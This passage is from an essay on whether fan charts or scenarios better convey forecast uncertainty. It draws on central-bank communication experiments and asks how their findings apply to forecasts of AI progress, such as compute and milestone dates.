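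Taylor also defends the fan chart, arguing that the uncertainty remains even if the Bank stops drawing it. McMahon and colleagues' experiment supports this, since fan charts did better than most alternatives and half of the public took a line alone as a sign of little uncertainty. But the experiment doesn't answer Bernanke's point about attention, because participants were paid to study each chart, and even a good chart can't inform people who never open the Bank's report. According to the Bank for International Settlements (2026), more central banks now use scenarios in addition to fan charts.

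McMahon and colleagues' paper does not compare fan charts with scenarios, the comparison most relevant to Bernanke's advice, but they may already have made it. A seminar abstract by McMahon (2025) describes the same 375 people also judging formats in "conditional settings", a term that covers scenarios. If each person judged five charts, there would be 1,875 sets of answers, but the published analysis uses 1,132. The other 743 are probably about scenarios. For now, the Bank has replaced fan charts, which half of the public could read correctly, with scenarios, which nobody has publicly tested in the same way.

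### From inflation and hurricanes to AI

None of these experiments used AI as a topic. People mistook a bare line for a confident forecast, took the edge of a band for the edge of a storm, and gave single lines too much weight. Those mistakes come from the display and would probably occur with any topic. The sizes of the effects are less likely to carry over to AI forecasts. British adults have lived with inflation and have a rough idea of what 3% means, but few people have a feel for an order of magnitude of effective compute.

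Readers who understand a fan chart's range of values at a given time could also misread its range of dates. McMahon and colleagues asked how likely inflation was to fall in a certain range at a given time, which a reader answers by looking up and down the chart. To find out when AI will reach a milestone, the reader has to look across. In the invented example with independent inputs, a fan chart of effective compute has an 80% band from 2.3 to 5.7 orders of magnitude after 4 years, with the central forecast in the middle. The milestone needs 4 orders of magnitude, and reading across at that level gives a band from 2.8 to 6.9 years, with the central forecast of 4 years much nearer the early end.

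The benefit of fan charts after a forecasting error is also harder to get with AI milestones. Participants in the experiment learned the outcome within minutes and could adjust, but an Automated Coder will arrive at most once, and until then readers see only revised forecasts. The result is more likely to hold for quantities measured every year, such as training compute, benchmark scores or revenue, because they are more like inflation in this respect.

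A direct test would not be expensive. McMahon and colleagues' survey took about 18 minutes and paid each of the 300 members of the public £3 plus a bonus of up to £2.10, for a total of at most £1,530.
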